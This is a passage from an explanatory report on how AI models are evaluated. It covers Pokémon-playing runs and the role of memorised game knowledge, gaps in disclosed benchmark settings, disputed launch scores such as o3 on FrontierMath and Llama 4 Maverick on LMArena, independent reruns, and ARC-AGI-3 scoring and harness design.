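Knowing the story may not be what made the difference, though. Hu also ran Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in the same harness on the same copy of *FireRed*. *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* reports that this model also predicted that a shop clerk would hand over Oak's Parcel. Yet after 1,999 turns and $16.60, it was only halfway through Viridian Forest and had no badge. This was partly because, while rewriting its notes, it accidentally dropped the line saying that it had delivered the parcel, and then spent about 470 turns trying to repeat the errand.

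Hu's explanation is that Kimi K3 remembered the outline of the story, while Fable 5 remembered something closer to a script, including the layout of the area. That may be right, but Fable 5 is also a stronger model in general, and two runs can't show whether it did better because it remembered more or because it played better.

### Games the model knew less well

A better way to separate them is to keep the same model and change the game. Hu has done this several times, and the table lists the main runs.

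| Game and model | Instructions | Turns | Cost | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FireRed*, Fable 5 | Original | 2,000 | $73.50 | First badge, then Route 3 |
| *FireRed*, Kimi K3 | Original | 1,999 | $16.60 | Viridian Forest, no badge |
| *Crystal*, Fable 5 | Probably original | 763, including restarts | Not stated | Stuck on the first route |
| *Sapphire*, Fable 5 | Revised | 2,000 | $93.87 | First badge, then the second gym |
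| *Team Rocket Edition*, Fable 5 | Probably revised | 2,000 | $113.44 | Partway through the first mission |

In the *Crystal* run, Fable 5 played the opening three times but never got across Route 29, the first stretch of road, before Hu's API credits ran out. It worked out that the ledges on the road could only be jumped in one direction and searched methodically for gaps, but didn't find the way through. The run would have scored 0.9% on VideoGameBench's scale, the same as GPT-4o, a model about two years older.

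Hu attributes the failure to a vaguer memory of *Crystal*. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against this. It quizzed leading models on how to progress through several Pokémon games and found them nearly perfect on *Crystal* as well as *Red*. The quiz doesn't rule out Hu's explanation, because a model could know the order of events in both games and still remember the maps of only one. But the three attempts totaled only 763 turns, about 250 each, and all ended on the same road, so one confusing piece of scenery could also account for the failure.

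Hu chose *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made Spanish game from January 2026, in a Chinese translation, as a game the model could not have memorised. The player is a recruit in the criminal gang that is the enemy in the official games. Fable 5 played for 8 hours 43 minutes, at a cost of $113.44, and got partway through the first mission of the prologue, which Hu estimates is about 1% of the story.

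After losing to another recruit, the model wrote down a plan for a rematch, trained and won. It had much more trouble finding its way around. At turn 456 it stood in front of the building where players heal their team and walked past it. More than a thousand turns later a character sent it to that building, but it went back to its starting base and never found the building again. The word "blocked" appears 905 times in its writing, compared with 264 in the *FireRed* run.

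Comparing 1% with 10% makes the gap look larger than it was, because the fan-made game is probably two or three times as long as *FireRed*. A person would take 40 to 60 minutes to get as far as Fable 5 did in the fan-made game, and two and a half to three hours to get as far as it did in *FireRed*. The difference is still large, at roughly threefold.

Hu admits that the comparison is imperfect. The fan-made game opens in a maze-like warehouse that is much harder to navigate than Pallet Town, and there was only one run of each game. The fan-made game was also partly familiar to the model, which recalled that the warehouse, taken from the original *FireRed*, had doors with passwords. Hu also describes the harness as unchanged, although the instructions were rewritten between the two runs.

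If the fan-game run used the revised instructions, as the dates suggest, *Sapphire* is the better comparison. The extra cost of the unfamiliar fan game then falls from 54% to 21%, so the new instructions probably caused some of the increase that Hu attributes to not having a walkthrough. The gap in progress grows, however, because Fable 5 reached the second gym in *Sapphire* but did not finish the first mission in the fan game.

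Ashok and colleagues provide the closest independent test of the memory explanation. They built one harness in which Gemini 3.6 Flash played official and fan-made games. In *Red*, the system's first goal was to trigger a meeting with Professor Oak by trying to leave town. Within 100 cycles it had chosen a Pokémon, beaten its rival, collected the parcel and headed back with it. In *Pokémon Brown*, a fan-made game, it wandered in and out of houses in the first town and never tried the road south, where it would have received its first Pokémon. The results for *Crystal* and the fan-made *Prism* were similar. On the quiz about how to progress, models got less than 30% of the steps right for the fan-made games.

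This comparison has some of the same weaknesses as Hu's. *Brown* makes the player walk to another town before anything happens, which could be difficult even for a system that had memorised nothing about either game. Still, a different team found the same pattern with a different model and harness, which makes it less likely that Hu's result came from an unlucky choice of maze.

Memory alone is not enough to play a game well. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of browser adventure games, describes a case in which GPT-4o knew what to do but failed to do it. GPT-4o also did worse overall than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which showed no sign of having seen the games before. In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), models that were better at ordering shuffled frames of *Super Mario Bros.* were not reliably better at playing it. Someone who has memorised a walkthrough still has to recognise the right door and walk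 through it, and Fable 5 did this for 2,000 turns from pictures alone. This is a real ability, though a narrower one than finding a way through an unknown world.

Hu has proposed two further experiments. One would use *FireRed* with its map rearranged, so that everything looked familiar but the remembered directions were wrong. If Fable 5 still made good progress, it would have to be navigating by sight. The other would quiz models from several companies on obscure details of *FireRed*, to see whether Claude knows the game unusually well. Hu wonders whether Anthropic trained Claude on Pokémon specifically, but has no evidence that it did. Neither experiment appears in the list of posts on Hu's blog.

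## Surveys of what published results leave out

Most published scores have gaps like the ones Hu found in Anthropic's description of its Pokémon harness. Researchers have counted these gaps across tens of thousands of results in a database and by reading a dozen papers closely. The database counts can overstate what testers left out, because a setting missing from the database may have been published elsewhere.

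### A common format for results

Testers publish scores in papers, blog posts, leaderboards and log files, rarely in the same format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared database that converts these scores to a single format. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

Each record covers one evaluation run and has up to five parts:

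- the source, including whether the developer or someone else ran the test, and whether the contributor copied the result from a document;
- the model, and which company's API or which software the tester used to run it;
- the settings, such as the number of samples;
- the score, with its range and whether higher is better (0.31 is good on a test of toxic language and poor on a coding test);
- optionally, the individual prompts, answers and tool calls.

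Contributors can leave out a setting they don't know, and the record lists it as unknown instead of using a default. A stricter format would have excluded most older results.

The format is most useful when two results conflict. Testers have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, because they used different harnesses. A reader who saw only one score would have no reason to doubt it. The database keeps both as valid records, so readers can find the conflict and its cause in one place.

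### How much is missing

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, used this database to count gaps in published results. In June 2026 their collection had 101,955 results from 30 organisations, drawn from harness logs, leaderboards and direct contributions. The team matched different names for the same model or benchmark, then sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric (the scoring rule, such as accuracy).

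For most tests, they looked for only two settings, temperature and maximum output length. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each token, and a low output limit can cut a model off before it answers. For agentic tests, in which a model works through many steps with tools, they also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

Of the 50,461 combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one of these. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agentic result lacked both extra items. Even a result that included every item might not be repeatable, because the team did not check whether the hardware or random seed was reported.

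On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside testers had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside testers' contained 16.6% of them on average. Part of this difference may come from how the records reached the database. A harness log usually includes the settings automatically, but someone has to copy a developer's score from a web page or PDF, and may not copy the appendix that gives the temperature. The 96.5% is therefore the share of results that a reader could not rerun from the database alone. The share whose settings nobody published must be lower, though it could still be very high.

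Temperature also matters less than it used to. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* says the model ignores temperature and two related settings, and that developers should choose a thinking level instead. A report of that model's score can therefore omit the temperature, but it needs to give the thinking level, which the June survey's minimum did not include.

When a report leaves out a setting, its score may still be correct, but a disagreement with another score is hard to resolve. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics test, range from 84.7% to 98.9%, and without the settings a reader can't tell which score to believe.

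Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, so there was usually no second score to compare. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale.

Some of those disagreements may not be real. The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance, and on a 30-question test, a difference of two answers changes the score by 6.7 points. When the team checked a sample of its name matching, 98.3% of the model matches were correct but only 77.4% of the benchmark matches were, so some of the conflicting scores may come from different tests. In one of the team's examples, Hugging Face reports a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on a harder version of MMLU, and Arcadia Impact reports 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, and the two organisations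 may have tested different ones.

### A new definition of "missing"

By November 2026, the website of the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* project covered 134,652 combinations, 78% of which had at least one undisclosed setting. The project had changed its definition since its earlier figure, so the apparent rapid progress may not reflect better disclosure.

| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
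| Combinations | 50,461 | 134,652 |
| Settings required | Two, or four for agentic tests | Up to eight, depending on the kind of run |
| At least one missing | 96.5% | 78% |
| Sampling settings missing | 93.9% (temperature) | 76% (temperature or a related setting) |
| Output limit missing | 95.6% | 77% |
| Parties disagree by more than 5% | 51.9% of 181 groups | 21% |

EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* defines the eight items as the sampling settings, reasoning budget, output limit, harness, harness version, handling of long contexts, test set and number of attempts. The list is longer than before, but parts of it are easier to satisfy. Filling in any one of several related fields now counts as disclosing an item. The new rules also don't require a temperature or an output limit for multiple-choice tests in which the model writes nothing and the tester reads the probability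 it gives to each option.

They also skip the reasoning and agentic items when a record doesn't indicate whether the run used reasoning or an agentic setup. A sparse record can therefore get fewer checks than a fuller one.

The gaps for sampling settings and output limits both shrank by about 18 points. The new rules may have exempted a large block of tests, but a large batch of well-documented new results could also have caused the drop. Without a single definition for both collections, the figures can't show whether testers disclose more than they did in June.

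The fall in disagreement from 51.9% to 21% is no easier to interpret, because the June figure was based on so few cases. The November site attributes 92% of its combinations to third parties and 8% to developers. If the June pattern still holds, most of the third-party scores are the only ones for that model and test, so the 92% doesn't measure how many developer claims outsiders have checked.

### Twelve benchmark papers

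Original papers can contain details that never reached a database. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) started reading them for *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two scores for the same model on the same coding benchmark that differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon with both reports and still didn't know which score to cite.

One audit of twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks scored each paper on five fields: the exact benchmark version, the harness, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. Each field earned 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none, and a paper's score was the average of the fields that applied to it.

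The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older, static tests averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running a model or fully identified the software environment. Some gave a label for the environment, but the maintainers can later move a label to a different version. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wanted a digest, a fingerprint that changes whenever the contents do.

They suggest that the harness field, which did not apply to the older tests, pulled the agent papers' average down. But by their own scores, removing that field would lower the average slightly, to 0.36. Most of the gap comes from cost (0.00 against 0.50) and identifying the benchmark (0.56 against 1.00).

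A single auditor scored the papers in one pass and was not entirely consistent. A paper should have got full marks for settings if it named the sampling method and the number of attempts. The SWE-bench paper did both but got half marks because it didn't name the software that ran one of the models. The AgentBench paper had the same omission and got full marks. Correcting either score would move the agent average by only about 0.01, so the averages are more reliable than the scores of individual papers. The auditor also scored the OSWorld and MLE-bench papers from their abstracts and code repositories, because the web versions of the full text failed to convert. Some of the details scored zero as missing may be in the full text.

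Twelve hand-picked papers can't represent the whole field, and they show how researchers introduced these benchmarks, which may differ from how companies report scores on them now. The audit also measured disclosure rather than quality, so a careful experiment could score 0.20 and a test whose answers had leaked into the training data could score 1.0. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found many omissions but no false statements. They recommend that harnesses automatically save their settings to a file after each run. They provide a program to check these files, but it would accept a temperature of 999 because it checks only the format.

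### One launch week

Four AI developers released new models in the first week of September 2026. The published scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software engineering tasks, were 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) warns against reading these scores as a ranking, because the developers used different setups and disclosed only parts of them. The gap between the top two scores is also only about one and a half tasks.

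Each launch came with a table comparing the new model to its rivals, and many of the rivals' numbers were second-hand. Google and Meta said they took many of them from public leaderboards or the rivals' own announcements. OpenAI gave sources for some, and Marie noticed that other rows matched Anthropic's figures exactly. Marie accepts reusing a published score, which can be fairer than rerunning a rival's model in an unfamiliar harness. But the comparison can be unfair if the new model gets a fresh run, a tuned harness and the highest effort setting, while its rivals' scores come from older or weaker setups.

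The tables also disagreed about the same models:

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 75.4% | 68.3% | 70.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, AutomationBench (business workflows) | 26.9% | 50.3% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% | 18.1% |

A footnote in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, probably explains part of the gap in the first row. Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading, whereas OpenAI used the official settings on a subset of tasks that work offline. The AutomationBench gap is stranger, because Meta gave its rivals scores more than 20 points higher than Anthropic did. A different version of the benchmark, harness or scoring rule is a more likely cause than an attempt by Meta to make its rivals look weak, which would have lowered their scores.

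OpenAI explains in a footnote that GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% on a new hacking test is an artifact of the test's 300-turn limit, and that the model reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. The table still shows 5.5%, next to 39.0% for Astra. OpenAI also notes that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", but doesn't specify which effort level produced each one. The highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. If a model performed equally well at five effort levels, and each measurement had a standard error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 2.3 points too high on average.

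OpenAI's table has no margins of error. Anthropic gave them for at least one benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, where the AI software company Vellum reports standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points. Anthropic also compared its results on that test with the public leaderboard's, according to Tabbit. Opus 5 scored 29.0% in Anthropic's setup and 30.0% on the leaderboard, while Fable 5 scored 24.7% in Anthropic's setup and 21.4% on the leaderboard. Anthropic attributed the differences to noise.

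Google spread its information about Gemini 3.8 Flash over several documents. The developer guide lists scores on seven benchmarks without stating the harness or which of the model's three thinking levels was used. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), refers readers to a separate page for the methodology. Anyone who entered the scores in a database from the guide alone would have to leave those settings blank, even if the methodology page gave them.

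Meta's methodology document specified maximum reasoning effort for Muse Spark, as IntuitionLabs notes. But Meta ran the DeepSWE test itself, and the benchmark's public leaderboard did not yet include the 75.4% score on 4 September, according to Tenten (2026). Tenten first described a comparison run by Meta as a third-party leaderboard result, then corrected the article. OpenAI's table leaves out Meta, so Astra has the highest DeepSWE score in it.

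Launch tables can also change after publication. Vellum copied OpenAI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores as 57.7% for Astra, 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5. OpenAI's page later listed 57.9%, 52.6% and 44.5%, with no footnote about the change. A database entry based on the earlier table would no longer match its source.

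## What happened when outsiders reran published scores

Outsiders can check a score published without its test settings by rerunning the test. They have done this for roughly a hundred published results and confirmed most of the scores. In the two best-known disputes, a company had tested one version of its model and released another.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, one of the headline results was on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished, research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI had written with OpenAI's funding. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the launch livestream that every model on the market scored below 2%, and that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". These settings let o3 use an unusually large amount of computing while answering each problem.

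OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch AI tested the released model and published the result, a score of about 10%, on 18 April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes three possible explanations from Epoch AI for the gap between its o3 score and OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used a better harness, allowed more computing, or tested o3 on different problems, with 180 in its set and 290 in Epoch AI's newer one. The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. o3's score of 10% on the newer set is 29 correct answers. If that set contained all 180 older problems, o3 would have scored at most 16% on the older set, even if all 29 correct answers were among them.

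The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a version of o3 before its release, wrote that the public o3 was "a different model", tuned for chat and products, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. The released o3 also did significantly worse on the foundation's reasoning tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said on a livestream that the company had optimised the released model for speed, cost and everyday use, and that its benchmark results might therefore differ.

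OpenAI's 25% may well have been accurate for the version of o3 it tested in December, but no outsider can rerun that version because OpenAI never released it. The company's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. But people who paid for o3 in April got a model that scored about 10%, after four months of publicity about 25%.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Both of o3's scores came from earlier versions of the benchmark, so neither measures exactly how much of this mathematics the model could do.

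### Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena is a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it reported a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, according to launch text quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. This was not the version that people could download.

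After users raised questions, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, including the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. LMArena also added the downloadable version to its leaderboard. That version ranked 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

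Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had included the word "Experimental" in the model's name. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

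This dispute was easier to settle than the one about o3, because LMArena had run the original test and still had the records. Epoch AI could test only the released o3 and had to guess what OpenAI had done in December.

### What changed afterwards

LMArena updated its policies for model providers after the Maverick dispute, saying it wanted evaluations to be fair and reproducible. Developers still run most of their launch tests themselves, though an outside result is sometimes available the same day.

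Reported scores can still change around a model's launch, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published page gave 99.99%. Some rivals' scores also changed. On one evaluation, Fable 5.1's score dropped from 87.8% to 78% within three hours of the first snapshot, and stood at 83% the next day.

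An OpenAI spokesperson said the company always verifies results before publication and that changes between a draft and the final version are normal. The company also pointed out that the ARC Prize Foundation had measured 99.9% in its own assessment, under favourable conditions. Readers therefore had an outside figure for Astra almost immediately, compared with a four-month wait for one on o3's FrontierMath score.

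### Epoch AI's check of eight developers

Disputes that make the news are a poor guide to how often published scores are wrong. Epoch AI checked scores more systematically using GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score with the score it measured itself. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

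| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

To judge whether a difference could be chance, Epoch AI divided it by the standard error of its own score:

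z = (published score − Epoch AI's score) ÷ standard error

For GPT-5, z is (85.7 − 84.5) ÷ 2.2, or about 0.55. A difference is usually considered significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. All eight z values were between −1 and 1, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. Even Maverick's score on this test was about what Meta had reported.

The check would have caught only large exaggerations. The standard errors ranged from 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer could have overstated its score by roughly 4 to 6 points without crossing the threshold. Seven developers reported their own scores, and six of those scores were higher than Epoch AI's, with an average difference of 1.1 points across all seven. The gap could be due to chance, better prompts, or a habit of publishing the better of two runs.

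The sample also leaves out at least one large gap. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. That gives a z of about 3.3, well above the threshold. The comparison excluded this model because it used Anthropic's newer and stronger Opus 4.1 instead. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but says the exact cause is hard to determine.

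Sometimes the rerun produces the misleading score. Epoch AI gives no credit for answers in the wrong format. Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing, mostly because it failed to follow the answer format. A developer who reported a higher score from a more lenient grader would not have been exaggerating the model's knowledge of science.

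### Recovering the missing tools for gpt-oss

Scores on coding tests can vary more between evaluators because the model needs tools to edit files and run programs. In August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and reported that it solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The same model scored 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which used a general-purpose open-source harness.

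Anyone could download the models, but OpenAI had not released its harness or fully described the tools. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, worked out a substitute from the way the models behaved:

1. Mavrin read the leaderboard's transcripts and found that the larger model had called a tool named "apply_patch" 860 times, although the harness had no such tool. This looked like an error, but Mavrin took it to be a habit from training and added the tool, borrowing it from OpenAI's coding program Codex.
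2. To find other tools, Mavrin gave the smaller model 651 pieces of reasoning from earlier runs, with no tools defined, and recorded what it tried to call. The most common were a tool for running commands and one for listing the contents of folders.
3. When Mavrin asked the model to describe its tools, it named more than 170, most of them invented. Mavrin compared the names with the calls it actually made and discarded those it only talked about.
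4. OpenAI's documentation puts tool definitions in the developer message, one of the sets of instructions at the start of a run. The model still didn't use the tools reliably until Mavrin moved them to the system message. On prompts that asked it to explore a project, it then called the folder-listing tool 99% of the time, up from 29% with no tools defined.
5. Mavrin wrote a new harness that used Harmony, the message format in which OpenAI had trained the models. Other software converted the messages to a more common format, which could distort them.

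In this harness, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified at high reasoning effort, compared with OpenAI's 60.7%, and 53.3% at medium effort, compared with 53.2%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it scored 91.7% with tools, compared with a published 90.4%. Mavrin calls this the first independent reproduction of OpenAI's scores, but it was a replication because OpenAI's harness remained private.

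Three matches this close are strong evidence that the smaller model can do what OpenAI reported, but they don't prove that OpenAI used the same setup. Mavrin's harness retried faulty tool calls up to ten times. At high effort, Mavrin also reran attempts that exceeded the model's working memory, until the model reached a final answer. A stricter tester would have counted those attempts as failures, and Mavrin doesn't report how many there were.

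It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the tools and how much from the message format. Mavrin did not rerun the larger model, so the explanation for its 36-point gap was still an inference.

### Sixty-six scores in one harness

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's AWS AI Labs supplied the missing result in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*. They ran both models in their own harness. On SWE-bench Verified, the larger one scored 64.6%, slightly above the published figure, and the smaller one scored 59.8%. These results make it hard to attribute the leaderboard's 26% to the model.

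These were two of the 66 published scores that the team tried to match. It tested 38 models from seven families on four coding benchmarks, though not every model on every benchmark, and produced about 154,000 transcripts. The team ran each model through the full benchmark five times and counted an attempt as failed even when the team's own infrastructure caused the failure.

The team then calculated a 95% confidence interval around each of its own scores. Of the published scores, 44 fell inside their intervals and counted as matched, 17 fell below and counted as exceeded, and five fell above and counted as not reached.

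| Model | Benchmark | Published score | Amazon team's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | SWE-bench Verified | 69.6% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2-codex | SWE-bench Pro | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | SWE-bench Pro | 53.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | SWE-bench Pro | 49.5% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | SWE-bench Pro | 51.2% | 47.4% |

None of the five fell short by more than four points. Four were on SWE-bench Pro, whose public test environments accidentally include later versions of the code, so a model can look up the fix. The developers' runs may have benefited from this more than the Amazon team's did. The leak also raised some of the team's own scores, so a few of the successes on that benchmark are doubtful too.

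The study reran three of the DeepSWE scores from the September 2026 launches. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.2%, compared with the 75.4% Meta reported. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.1%, compared with Google's 73.7%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 77.7%, compared with OpenAI's 74.1%. These results support the developers' figures, but the margins of error, about 3.5 points either way, were too wide to rank the three models.

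Some published scores were much lower than what the model could achieve. In outside reruns, Gemini 3 Flash scored 63.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, compared with a published 47.6%, and Kimi K3 scored 77.0% on DeepSWE, compared with 67.5%. Developers don't always find the best harness for their own models, even though they have an incentive to report high scores.

The reruns matched or exceeded 61 of the 66 published scores, but six of those 66 came from the maker of DeepSWE rather than from the models' developers. Without them, the count is 55 out of 60. On Terminal-Bench 2, the intervals were also wide, extending more than four points either way for most models, so GPT-5.4's rerun score of 72.6% counted as a match for the published 75.1%.

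The harness also treated the model families differently. Its prompts gave some Claude models a target, such as making at least 50 tool calls. Gemini and Grok models responded to such targets by making empty calls, so the researchers told them instead to use tools as much as possible. The harness gave GPT models a version of the patch tool that gpt-oss had been trying to call.

These adjustments are reasonable for testing whether a published score is attainable. But the researchers knew the published scores, so they could keep improving the harness when a model fell short. Someone who puts the same model in an ordinary coding tool may get a much lower score, as happened with gpt-oss on the leaderboard.

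### Rerunning HELM with its original code

Mavrin and the Amazon team both had to build new harnesses. Batzner and colleagues came closer to a true reproduction with HELM, a public testing framework that releases its code and its results for individual questions. They reran three small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen tests and compared the scores question by question.

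The results mostly agreed, as IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* also notes. The exceptions had fairly mundane causes:

- On a test of matching product listings, the official run and the rerun had no questions in common. Both had followed the same recipe, but a change in the data-processing software had put the rows in a different order, and so the recipe picked different examples.
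- On one reasoning test, the official record for Pythia contained only empty answers, all scored as zero. The rerun produced real answers and a low score above zero, so the fault was in the original.
- On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 8% of the individual scores differed, which is consistent with randomness in how the models choose their words.

HELM's maintainers had published these results to compare other people's models, so a product launch can't explain the errors. Some results differed when rerun, even though the code, the model and the original answers were all public. A mismatch of a few points on a closed model, with half the settings unreported, is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty.

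### What a failed match usually means

None of these reruns showed that a developer had invented a score. The large gaps with a reasonably clear cause came from differences in the model version, the computing or the harness that the developer had not fully explained. The Maverick case comes closest to a false claim, because readers could easily assume the rating was for the model they were about to download. The gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Amazon team's five small misses have no confirmed cause.

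This record is reassuring, but reruns are better at confirming a score than at refuting one. An outsider who gets the same score shows that the model can reach it, but if the outsider's score is lower, the developer can always attribute the gap to a better harness or more computing. Nobody can disprove this without details of the developer's setup, so a score that a developer had inflated by five points would look like an honest score from an undisclosed setup.

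The scores that outsiders rerun are also not typical, because open models and short question-and-answer tests are the easiest to repeat. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the roughly 230,000 results in their database would cost between about $4,000 and $368,000, depending on the price of the models. Even the higher figure assumes short answers and leaves out agentic tests and repeated runs. Few outsiders other than Amazon could afford 154,000 coding runs.

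The high rate of matches therefore applies to standard tests of models that outsiders can use. It provides little evidence about unreleased models or long runs such as Fable 5's *FireRed* playthrough.

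## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

The harness is often the reason an outside rerun fails to match a published score, but a rerun usually differs from the original in several other ways. A cleaner test is to run one model twice on the same tasks and change only the harness. The most dramatic results of this kind come from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, where OpenAI nearly tripled its model's score in July 2026 by changing how the harness handled the model's memory.

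### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of how well AI systems learn new things. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players get no instructions and have to work out the controls and the goal over a series of levels that build on one another. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid resemblance to existing video games, so memorised walkthroughs, which probably helped Fable 5 in *FireRed*, should be of little use.

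Anyone can play 25 of the games. Another 55 are "semi-private", which means the foundation does not publish them but sends them to commercial models through the developers' APIs. It reserves the last 55 for a competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of the ten finished.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs as well as how far it gets. For each completed level,

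level score = (human's actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human figure comes from roughly the median player among those who finished the level. If that player needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* adds a few limits. A level score can't exceed 115%, later levels count for more than earlier ones, and unfinished levels cap the score for the whole game. A model that finishes four levels out of five can get at most

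(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 66.7%.

The final score is the average across games, so 50% doesn't mean a model solved half of them. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%. ARC Prize first compared models with the second-best person on each level, then switched to the median, which is a less strict standard.

### OpenAI's two settings

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. The foundation's very simple harness showed the model the game's recent history, told it to win, and carried out the last action in its reply. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls this testing without a harness, although some software still has to determine how much of its own past the model can see.

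By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8% on the semi-private games, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had finished *FireRed*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which reviewed 160 replays by two earlier models, prompted OpenAI to examine some of Sol's attempts. OpenAI found two problems in the harness.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Suppose a model pushes a block, sees it slide, and concludes that blocks slide until they hit a wall. It then plans four moves and makes the first. On the next turn it can still see that move and any short note in its reply, but not the rule or the other three moves. It has to work them out again, which takes time and may give a different answer. If it repeats an experiment, it also wastes actions, and the scoring formula squares the penalty.

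The other problem was that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold at most 42 grids. People need about 50 actions for one of the longer levels in the public games. A model could therefore lose the beginning of a level before reaching its end, along with the earlier levels where it had learned the rules.

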